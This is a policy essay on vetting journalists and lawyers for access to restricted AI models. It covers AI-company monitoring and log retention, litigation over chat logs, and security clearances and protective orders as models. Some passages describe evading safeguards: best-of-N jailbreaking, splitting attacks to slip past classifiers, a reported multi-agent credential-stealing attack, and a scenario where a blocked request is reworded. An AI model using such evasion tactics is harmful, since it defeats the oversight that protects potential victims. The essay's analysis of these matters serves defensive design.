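An email from an institutional address is the weakest evidence that the applicant controls that address. The FBI's *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (2024) shows how the North Korean group Kimsuky made messages appear to come from a think tank's real address. The think tank had a system for detecting forged mail, but its settings called for no action when a message failed the test. In another message, the hackers posed as a journalist, said the journalist's work account would soon be blocked,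 and asked for replies to a personal one. A gatekeeper can defeat both tricks by sending a code to the official address, because someone who is only impersonating the address's owner won't receive it, although a hacker who can read the mailbox will.

Biometric Update points out that a hardware key protects only logins after enrollment. It would have defeated the fake Microsoft page, but it doesn't verify that the person who enrolled it was honest, and it doesn't protect a session that has already begun. When someone logs in, the browser stores a token to keep them logged in, and malware can copy that token. The security company Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of tokens that still worked, according to *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026).

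Calling an editor works only if the reviewer finds the number independently, since an impostor can supply a false one. The FBI team's choice in 2007 suggests that impostors take this check seriously. An editor can also confirm whether the newsroom commissioned the project, so the call is one of the few checks that might catch a real reporter who is lying about the purpose. It is less useful when the editor is part of the deception, as at a government propaganda channel.

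Peers can judge things an outsider can't, such as whether a human-rights group has really done the work it lists. But they must contact the applicant through a channel they already use, or they may vouch for someone who has hijacked the applicant's account. A reputation score has the same weakness. After the forged police requests, a former FBI agent founded a startup that would give police a kind of credit rating for trustworthiness, KrebsOnSecurity reported. Anyone who hijacked a highly rated officer's account would also get the officer's rating.

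### One thousand applicants

Even an accurate check flags mostly genuine applicants when impostors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and a check flags 90 percent of impostors and 5 percent of genuine applicants. It would flag nine impostors and about 50 genuine applicants, so only about 15 percent of the people flagged would be impostors.

Using odds makes it easy to add a second check to the calculation. Before any check, the odds that an applicant is an impostor are 1 to 99. The first check is 18 times as likely to flag an impostor as a genuine applicant (90 percent against 5), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, the same 15 percent as before. If a second, equally accurate check also flags the applicant, the odds rise 18-fold again, to 324 to 99, or about 77 percent.

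What the second check achieves depends on how the gatekeeper combines the results:

| Rule | Impostors admitted | Genuine applicants refused | Share of refusals that are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | About 50 | 15% |
| Refuse only if both checks flag | About 2 | 2 or 3 | 77% |
| Refuse if either check flags | 0.1 on average | About 97 | 9% |

An extra impostor does little harm when the program only subsidizes use of a public model, so a gatekeeper can refuse only the people whom both checks flag. For a model that can write exploits, a gatekeeper would want to stop anyone whom either check flags. But more than nine in ten of those people are genuine, so a flag should lead to a closer review by a person, not an automatic refusal.

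All of this assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an impostor who passes one is no more likely than other impostors to pass the other. A selfie check and a call to an editor are fairly close to independent because they rely on different evidence. But if the checks are a code sent to an email address and a reply from that address, someone who has hijacked the account passes both, so the second check adds almost nothing.

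The share of impostors among applicants matters as much as the accuracy of the check. If only 1 applicant in 1,000 were an impostor, fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct. If newsrooms became known as an easy way to get a dangerous model and 100 in 1,000 were impostors, two thirds of the flags would be correct, but ten impostors would pass a single check. A gatekeeper therefore has to keep revising its rules, and it should track how many flagged applicants turn out to be impostors.

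### Who gets flagged by mistake

The 5 percent error rate is an average, and the check will wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Suppose 190 of the 990 genuine applicants are freelancers, exiles or members of small groups in countries with hostile governments, and the check wrongly flags 20 percent of them but only 1.4 percent of the other 800, who have staff jobs and current papers. The overall rate is still about 5 percent, but 38 of the 49 people wrongly flagged come from less than a fifth of the genuine applicants.

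Genuine applicants who fail one check may fail a second for the same reason. A freelancer between commissions has no institutional address and no editor to confirm the project. An exile may not be able to renew a passport, since governments can refuse documents to their critics abroad. In 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from issuing passports, so citizens abroad had to go home to get one, and an exiled reporter who did so could be arrested. Anthropic requires a valid government ID and asks that the name on the evidence match the person it verifies, which is a problem for anyone who writes under a pseudonym for safety.

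A hostile government can refuse to register a real human-rights group and quickly register a fake one, with genuine papers and an official who will confirm them by phone. A check of the business registry could then flag the real group and pass the impostor. Calling a local newsroom to verify a reporter can also be dangerous, because a government that taps the newsroom's phones would learn what the reporter is working on.

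A gatekeeper can reduce these errors by letting applicants prove the same thing in different ways. An exile could show a refugee travel document, and a freelancer could name editors from several past commissions. An unregistered group could ask two organizations abroad that have published work with it to vouch for it, as long as the reviewer contacts those organizations through their public addresses. These checks take more staff time than scanning a passport, so applicants will wait longer unless the gatekeeper funds that time.

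## Monitoring for abuse without exposing sources or clients

AI companies check an applicant's identity once, but someone could steal that applicant's login a week later, so the companies also monitor what approved users do with a model. Doing this well requires storing prompts and outputs for a while, and a reporter's or lawyer's prompts can be as sensitive as their notebooks. A reporter who uploads a leaked memo and asks which departments would have received it has given the company a shortlist of possible sources. A defense lawyer who asks how a jury might react to a certain bank transfer has revealed the weak point in the client's case.

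### What each kind of monitoring has to store

A live classifier needs each request and answer only while screening them, so the company can delete both afterwards. It is good at catching blunt requests, such as one for software that locks a victim's files, but it works with little context.

Reviewing a whole conversation gives a person or another AI system more context for judging whether a question about malware came from someone analyzing it or someone writing it. The company has to keep the conversation until the review is finished.

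Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker slightly rewords the same request, sometimes hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each version had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that examines one request at a time can't link them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real attack on roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Stored traffic can also expose a stolen login, because the thief will probably behave differently from the real user.

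Patterns that suggest abuse can also appear in an honest reporter's questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A reporter investigating a break-in at that company would ask much the same questions.

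Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage to find such patterns. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small set of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged conversations and anything the law requires it to keep. A newsroom's chats about leaked spyware are among its most sensitive, and under these exceptions they are also among those Anthropic is most likely to read and keep.

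### How stored logs reach other people

Hackers can steal logs, and companies sometimes leave them exposed. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories.

Police and prosecutors can demand logs with a subpoena or search warrant. In a 2025 child-abuse investigation, US agents obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on a user who had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts. The demand goes to the company, and a court can forbid it to tell the customer, who then can't fight an order they don't know about. In early 2021 the Justice Department got a secret order requiring Google, which ran the New York Times's email, to hand over the email records of four Times reporters. After Google resisted and insisted on telling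 the Times, prosecutors let a Times lawyer know but barred him from telling the newsroom. They dropped the demand that June.

In civil lawsuits, the other side can demand logs during discovery, when each party must hand over relevant evidence. The biggest such demand so far came from news organizations.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They argued that OpenAI might be deleting evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

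According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the retention of deleted chats affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. A freelancer on a Plus plan could therefore delete a chat about a source without OpenAI erasing it, while a large newspaper with an Enterprise contract kept its usual protection.

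The general duty ended on September 26, 2025, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also continue to save logs from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed. Most look like small news sites, but one belongs to the Deccan Herald, a large Indian newspaper. OpenAI could therefore be storing the chats of a reporter at one of these outlets because of a lawsuit between other companies.

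Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample excluded business and API customers. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The National Law Review lists three safeguards Wang considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties use the material.

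Removing names and addresses from the logs protects someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe, but it does much less for a reporter who pasted in a leaked memo. The source's employer can recognize the memo and may know that only six people received it. The court order helps more in this case because it keeps the logs from the employer.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the logs were "recently discovered" and anonymous, and that the parties would discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference.

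In a filing quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, OpenAI accuses the publishers of "striking hypocrisy" for refusing to produce their own chat logs on the grounds that employees might have entered sensitive information. The publishers may well have been right about their employees, but any reporter whose chats were in the sample could also have entered sensitive information.

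### Whether a chat with a model is privileged

Investigators can also find AI chats on the user's own devices. When FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, a finance executive accused of defrauding investors, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had used Claude to outline his defense after learning he was a target, and later shared the results with his lawyers. The government agreed not to read the documents until a judge had decided whether they were privileged.

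Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's chats with Claude. The privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice, but Heppner had not done so at his lawyers' direction. If they had told him to use it, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent.

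Heppner also invoked the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit. That claim failed because the documents were not made at his lawyers' request and did not record their strategy.

Other judges have protected AI chats. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case also decided in early 2026, a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to prepare her lawsuit against a former employer. The judge refused to make her hand over the material, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and that using it didn't disclose her work to her opponent. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* that prompts written by lawyers for authors suing OpenAI were protected because they revealed the lawyers' thinking.

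These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. That helped Warner, while Heppner faced criminal charges and his lawyers hadn't asked for the documents. But the judges disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot is like telling another person. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* concludes that Rakoff was probably right.

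The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that Rakoff did not decide what happens when a lawyer uses the model, when the tool isn't public, or when the provider has a different privacy policy. A defense lawyer who used a restricted model under a contract that banned training and staff review would be in a much stronger position than Heppner on all three points, but a defendant experimenting alone on a consumer plan would not.

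### What source-protection law covers

Journalists in Europe have the clearest protection. In 1989, William Goodwin, a trainee at the British magazine *The Engineer*, received confidential information about a company's finances. A court ordered him to reveal his source and fined him £5,000 when he refused. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the order violated his freedom of expression. A government can force a journalist to identify a source only if there is "an overriding requirement in the public interest".

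The protection of journalists' sources extends to records held by other companies. In *Sedletska v. Ukraine* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Ukraine because its courts had let investigators obtain 16 months of a reporter's phone data from her mobile operator. A demand for a reporter's chat logs from an AI company should meet the same standard. But the ruling binds governments, so it doesn't stop the company's own staff from reading the logs.

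Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act bars EU governments from forcing media outlets or their editorial staff to reveal sources. The same protection covers anyone who might have the information because of a "regular or professional relationship" with them. A company that supplies a newsroom's AI model arguably has such a relationship, though the text doesn't mention AI. Exceptions need a legal basis, an overriding public interest and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. The article doesn't bind an American prosecutor who serves an order on an American company.

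The US has no federal shield law, so reporters have long relied on the Justice Department's own rules. In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations, and in 2022 he made this a formal regulation. His successor, Pam Bondi, withdrew that protection in April 2025. Prosecutors can again use subpoenas, court orders and warrants, generally with the attorney general's approval and after trying other ways to get the information. The rules also apply to a reporter's communications records held by outside companies. But they are internal policy, so a reporter can't sue to enforce them, and the next attorney general can change them.

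The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 generally prohibits officials from searching for or seizing the work material of people who intend to publish it. This pushes investigators to use a subpoena, which the journalist can contest before complying. There are exceptions, including one for reporters who are themselves suspects. The act protects material "possessed by" the would-be publisher, which fits a laptop in a newsroom and perhaps files in a newspaper's own cloud account, but fits poorly with chat logs on Anthropic's servers.

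A newsroom that moves its AI logs from Anthropic's servers to a reporter's laptop would be no safer if agents seized the laptop. On January 14, 2026, FBI agents investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covered the federal workforce. They took her phone, two laptops and a watch. In February, Magistrate Judge William Porter criticized prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act when they applied for the warrant. He also refused to let a Justice Department team sort through the devices, comparing this to putting a fox in charge of a henhouse, and said the court would do it.

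The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises lawyers to read an AI tool's terms and privacy policy and find out who can see what they enter. It says that if the tool learns from users' inputs, lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering information about the case, and that standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion places no duty on the AI company.

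A newsroom or law firm is usually better protected when it holds the logs itself. It also finds out about any demand for them and can fight it.

### Ways to monitor with less exposure

#### Zero retention

The most private option is to run live classifiers and store nothing else, but providers usually still keep some data. Under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers but not the text itself. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

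In August 2026 Anthropic called its 30-day data retention rule essential, while OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models without holding customers' data. By November the two companies had similar designs, which still require the data to be stored but let the customer store it.

#### Logs that the customer stores

Anthropic opened its misuse-monitoring system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic explains how it works in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Prompts and outputs go to the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, or a stolen login. Alerts go to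 the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review the conversations. The system is free, but the customer pays for storage.

The alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. This works well if a thief has stolen one reporter's login, since the newspaper also wants to catch the thief, but badly if the whole newsroom is a front, because the people running it would be investigating themselves.

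OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, gives the company a little more information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company receives a limited signal showing the type and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversations, but a newspaper that did so to regain access could expose a source.

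Both systems are for organizations. OpenAI doesn't offer its zero-retention controls on its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, so most freelancers can't get them. A press-freedom group could perhaps run one account for many freelancers, if the AI company allowed it.

#### Keys held by two parties

The provider could instead store encrypted logs that it can't open alone. The software would split each conversation's key between two holders, such as the AI company and a press council, and then delete the original. It could use a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, which represents the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because lines of every slope pass through it. A third point, kept by a court-appointed trustee, would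 guard against losing one of the others.

Each conversation needs its own key, or opening one would open them all. Live classifiers would have to screen the text before encryption, so the arrangement protects stored logs but not conversations in progress. After an alert, both key holders would have to agree to open the conversation. A judge could still order both to open it, but a prosecutor could no longer get the text by pressuring one company in secret. Finding patterns is harder, because someone has to decrypt many conversations to compare them. Software in a sealed computing environment might do this without showing the text to staff, but people would then have to trust whoever built and checked that environment.

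#### Short retention

Deleting logs sooner reduces what a thief or litigant can get. If logs are deleted after 30 days and a newspaper publishes a story 60 days after finishing its research, a subpoena served the next day would yield little. But a patient attacker can spread the work over several months so that the logs never cover all of it at once. A judge can also order the deletions to stop, as Wang did.

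#### Independent reviewers

Courts have long dealt with seized files that mix evidence with privileged material. Prosecutors often appoint a "filter team" of colleagues not working on the case to remove anything the investigators shouldn't see. Judges increasingly doubt that this is enough. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped a filter team from reviewing a Baltimore law firm's emails, most of which had nothing to do with the client under investigation, and said a judge should decide which were privileged. After the FBI searched the office of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's lawyer, in 2018, the court appointed a retired judge to review the files.

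An AI company could do the same with alerts from newsrooms and law firms. An independent reviewer, preferably a media lawyer working with a security specialist, would read the flagged conversation and tell the company only whether it showed misuse and whether access should end. The reviewer would need to be on call at night and on weekends, since an attack could happen at any time. Neither the AI company nor the newsroom should choose the reviewer for a particular case, because both have a stake in the outcome.

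| Arrangement | Misuse it can still detect | Disclosure it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention with live classifiers | Obvious single requests; misses most patterns across conversations | Classifier results; material the law requires the company to keep |
| Logs stored by the customer | Patterns across conversations and stolen logins; weak if the customer itself is dishonest | Search or subpoena of the customer; theft from its cloud account; the alert itself |
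| Logs that need two keyholders | Single requests, and flagged conversations after both agree; patterns only with extra technology | A court order to both holders; collusion between them |
| Provider storage for 30 days | Patterns within that period; misses slower ones | Staff review of flagged chats; breach, subpoena or warrant before deletion; a court order to keep everything |
| Independent reviewer | Whatever the underlying logs allow, with a better chance of telling reporting from an attack | The reviewer sees the material and could leak it or receive a subpoena |

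A newsroom that regularly uses a restricted model would probably do best to store its own logs and have an independent reviewer examine disputed alerts. Without the reviewer, the company would have to take the newsroom's word, which is the main weakness of customer-held logs. Zero retention is enough for reading leaked documents with a public model, but it leaves too much undetected in exploit work, where a thief could get past the classifiers by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests.

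### An alarm during a leak investigation

Suppose an employee of a spyware company sends a newspaper 40,000 internal files. The newspaper uses a model with customer-held logs and has an agreement with an independent reviewer. Before uploading anything, a reporter removes the source's cover note and the hidden data that shows who last opened each file. Nobody types the source's name into the system. These steps protect the source more than any of the monitoring arrangements do, because nobody can extract information from a log that doesn't contain it. The files could still identify the source, since the company may have given each employee a slightly different version of a document.

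On the second day, the reporter asks the model to explain a script from the archive. A live classifier blocks the answer. She rewords the question, gets an explanation, and later asks which phones the script would work on. The monitoring system connects the requests and sends the newspaper an alert.

The newspaper's IT department would normally handle such alerts, but reading the transcript would let more people see the leaked files. The newspaper has therefore named a media lawyer and a security editor in advance to handle the alerts instead. They first phone the reporter to ask whether she made the requests. If she didn't, someone has stolen her login, and they cut it off immediately and tell the AI company, which they can do without exposing a source.

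The reporter did make the requests, so the two read the transcript and find that she also asked the model to repair a broken part of the script. She wanted to prove that the spyware worked, but a repaired exploit is dangerous on a newsroom laptop. They stop that part of the work, isolate the files, and arrange for a specialist lab to test the script. Then they tell the AI company that the requests came from an authorized reporter analyzing malware, that one request went too far, and that they have dealt with it.

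The company may not believe the reporter, since an impostor would write the same report. While the independent reviewer reads the transcript, the company could block further requests about exploits but let the reporter keep working on the contracts and emails. The reviewer confirms the account within a day or two, without telling the company what is in the files or naming the spyware company.

A month after publication, the spyware company sues the newspaper over stolen trade secrets and wants to find the leaker. The AI company has only a record that an alert occurred, so the spyware company has to ask the newspaper for the transcripts. The newspaper can object under a shield law or the First Amendment, but it can't delete the transcripts, because its duty to preserve evidence began when it expected a lawsuit. If the AI company had stored the chats, the spyware company could have subpoenaed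 them from it, and the AI company might have kept flagged chats past the 30-day limit.

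## Security clearances and protective orders as models

When a spyware company sues a newspaper over leaked files, it has to show the newspaper's lawyers some of the secrets it wants to protect. Courts handle this with a protective order, which lets named people see secret material in a case under set conditions. Governments use security clearances for people who need to read state secrets. Both let outsiders see material the owner would prefer to keep private, and both have a record of successes and failures going back decades.

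### Getting and losing a clearance

In the United States, a candidate for a security clearance needs a federal agency or contractor to sponsor them for a particular job, which excludes nearly every reporter. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against official records and interview people who know the candidate, and some agencies add a polygraph test.

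Adjudicators then weigh the findings under 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money problems and past mishandling of secrets. An old arrest doesn't necessarily disqualify an applicant. But a 1995 executive order requires agencies to resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so they deny clearance when they can't decide about someone.

Even with a security clearance, a person may see only the classified information their job requires, a rule called need to know. For example, someone cleared to work on submarines can't open files on spies in Moscow.

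An agency that wants to revoke a clearance normally has to give written reasons, let the person reply, and allow an appeal to a panel inside the agency, though the panel may not be sympathetic. *Lee v. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024), a federal appeals court decision, describes an FBI intelligence officer who had been a source for articles criticizing the bureau's polygraph testing. During a polygraph test in 2018, he refused to say more about what he had told the media. The panel upheld the revocation, citing that refusal among other reasons, and the FBI fired him because his job required a clearance.

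### Who can overrule a refusal

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, and he lost his job. According to the Federal Circuit's *Egan v. Department of the Navy* (1986), he had told the Navy that he had not had a problem with alcohol for more than three years, and had sent favorable statements from his supervisors. The Navy replied that this did not sufficiently explain or refute its reasons.

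In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of the Navy's decision to deny a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a clearance depends on a prediction of whether someone might compromise secrets, which outsiders without the necessary expertise cannot reasonably second-guess. Justice Byron White dissented, pointing out that the civil-service laws already provided a procedure that protected sensitive information and still gave the employee a hearing.

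In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that the case was originally about what Congress intended in a statute, but that officials and scholars often cite it to support broad or even unchecked presidential power. The D.C. Circuit has held that *Egan* blocks even discrimination claims about why an agency revoked a clearance, though judges may still examine the methods the agency used.

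Delay is hard to challenge too. HCAMag's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance* describes a man who lost a job offer from the US immigration agency after a year without a clearance. He said the agency had stalled to punish him for earlier discrimination complaints. The courts dismissed his case.

An AI developer could make Blackmun's argument about its own expertise, but the argument would be weaker. The Navy had to predict how Egan would behave over years of unsupervised work. A decision about six weeks of supervised access depends much more on the equipment, the plan and the named users, all of which an outside panel can inspect.

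### Revocations as pressure in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of several people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, the New York attorney general Letitia James and Mark Zaid. Zaid is a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. He had held a clearance for more than two decades. Agencies then refused to let him see classified documents, including some he had filed for his own clients.

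Judge Amir Ali of the federal district court in Washington blocked the revocation of Zaid's security clearance in December 2025, in a preliminary ruling in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). The government had admitted that it gave Zaid none of the usual process. Ali accepted that he couldn't decide whether Zaid deserved a clearance, but he could decide whether the government had skipped the individual assessment because of Zaid's clients, and he found that it had.

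The ruling gives Zaid only limited protection, because an agency could give him the full process and still revoke his clearance. The government said it would obey but left open revoking his clearance again for new reasons, as Foretek (2026) reports in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*. On appeal, it argued that courts may not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even race, religion or a refused bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. The judges heard the case in May 2026 and had not ruled by June, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

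Trump also issued orders against law firms that had worked for his opponents or for causes he disliked. The orders threatened to revoke lawyers' clearances, restrict their access to government buildings and cancel their clients' government contracts. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and four judges struck the orders down. Another firm, Paul Weiss, made a deal with the White House, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026). In March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind, and the court let them continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

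Trump revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials in August 2025. A year later, the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, accusing him of disclosing sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump. Newsday's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) reports that Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and has hired Zaid.

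A watchdog group whose access to Mythos depended on a government clearance would be about as vulnerable as Zaid. It might eventually win in court, but Zaid waited nine months for his first ruling, and in that time a group can lose its staff and the story it was working on.

### Who doesn't need a clearance

Federal judges and members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance. If the president's officials could investigate a judge and refuse to clear her, they could choose who hears cases against the government. The exemption protects the independence of the office and isn't evidence that judges are careful with secrets.

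Their staff do need clearances, as do defense lawyers who handle classified evidence, and executive agencies decide who gets them. A senator can therefore read a technical report on a spy satellite but may have no aide who is allowed to explain it. The need-to-know principle also limits Congress in practice, since presidents may restrict reports on some covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

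An AI company could safely copy part of this arrangement by treating courts and legislatures as eligible without vetting them. It would still have to vet the expert who will run the model. But if the company or the government could veto any expert, a court's exemption from vetting would be worth little.

### Secret evidence in criminal trials

A defendant can threaten to reveal state secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with this. A case can go through these steps:

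1. The judge orders everyone involved to protect the material. A court security officer arranges a secure room, safe storage, and clearances for the lawyers and court staff. The officer comes from the Justice Department but works for the court, separately from the prosecutors.
2. Prosecutors may ask the judge, without the defense present, for permission to remove classified details from the files they hand over. They can also replace a document with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove.
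3. The defense must say in writing which classified information it expects to reveal. If it doesn't, the judge can keep that information out of the trial.
4. The judge decides, usually at a closed hearing, which of those items the defense may use as evidence.
5. For those items, prosecutors can again propose a summary or an admission. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defense.
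6. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, though the judge may instead drop only some of them or decide the disputed point against the government.

Prosecutors can appeal against a disclosure order before the trial starts. They charged Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, with lying about the Iran-Contra affair. In 1989 the judge dismissed the case because the attorney general refused to let Fernandez reveal the locations of CIA stations.

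The government can therefore choose to keep its secrets, but if it does, it can't win the case. A similar rule would suit a lawsuit over an AI model. If a developer refused to let the court's expert test the version in dispute, the judge could assume that the results would have hurt the developer's case.

### Britain's special advocates

In Britain, special advocates are security-cleared barristers who can see secret evidence withheld from a party to the case. They can argue for its disclosure and challenge it while that party and the party's own lawyers are outside the room. Parliament created the role in 1997, mainly for foreigners whom the government wanted to deport on security grounds, and in 2013 extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases.

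After seeing the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. If the evidence places the person at a meeting in Leeds, the advocate may never learn that he was in hospital that day. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which heavily restricted suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively.

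A newsroom that hires an approved lab to test Mythos would have the same problem, because reporters who see only a reviewed summary can't tell which follow-up questions to ask. A neutral reviewer could screen the questions and answers between the reporters and the lab, removing only working attack code.

### A protective order for source code

Companies in patent and trade-secret cases often have to show each other their source code, the human-readable text of a program. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for these cases.

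The owner puts the code on a computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, usually at its lawyers' office. The other side's reviewers can read and search it during business hours, but can't copy it onto any device. The owner may watch them only to make sure nobody copies or sends anything. The reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for court filings or expert reports, and must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

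Before an outside expert sees the code, the side that hired the expert discloses the expert's résumé, current employer, recent sources of income and recent court testimony. The code's owner then commonly has one or two weeks to object in writing and in detail. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides. The owner has to show that the risk of harm, even with the proposed precautions, outweighs the other side's need for the expert to see the code.

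Breaking a protective order can lead to fines for contempt of court, payment of the other side's costs, or the loss of a claim. In a case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's lawyers failed to black out some of Apple's confidential license terms in an expert report, and the report reached dozens of Samsung employees. The judge blamed carelessness, but the law firm still had to pay about $2 million in costs in 2014.

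### Two cases about software

New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder and relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture from several people. His lawyers wanted an expert to check its roughly 170,000 lines of code for errors. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection on terms that included $1 million in liability for a breach. It also argued that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

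In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered access under a suitable protective order. The judges said that such an order could protect the company's trade secrets, and that the defendant had no other adequate way to check a new program that might help convict him. Cybergenetics had already offered some access, but an expert who risks $1 million under the company's terms for misplacing a notebook may decline the work. The case therefore also shows why someone neutral should set the terms.

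The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows the risk of letting a company control the computers on which outsiders inspect its material. OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024, its engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the original folder structure and file names. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested.

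### How the two methods compare

| | Security clearance | Protective order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The executive branch | A judge, if the parties disagree |
| Appeal | A panel inside the agency; courts review at most the process | A higher judge |
| Speed | Usually months | A week or two without an objection, longer with one |
| Scale | About four million people | A small number of named people in each case |
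| Penalty | Loss of the clearance and often the job; prosecution for leaks | Contempt, costs, or loss of a claim |

A protective order is much fairer to an applicant whom the secret's owner dislikes, but the parties have to argue about each expert again in the next case. A clearance takes longer to get but can then be used for many projects. A program for AI models could combine the two by checking a person's identity and record every year or two and deciding on access separately for each project.

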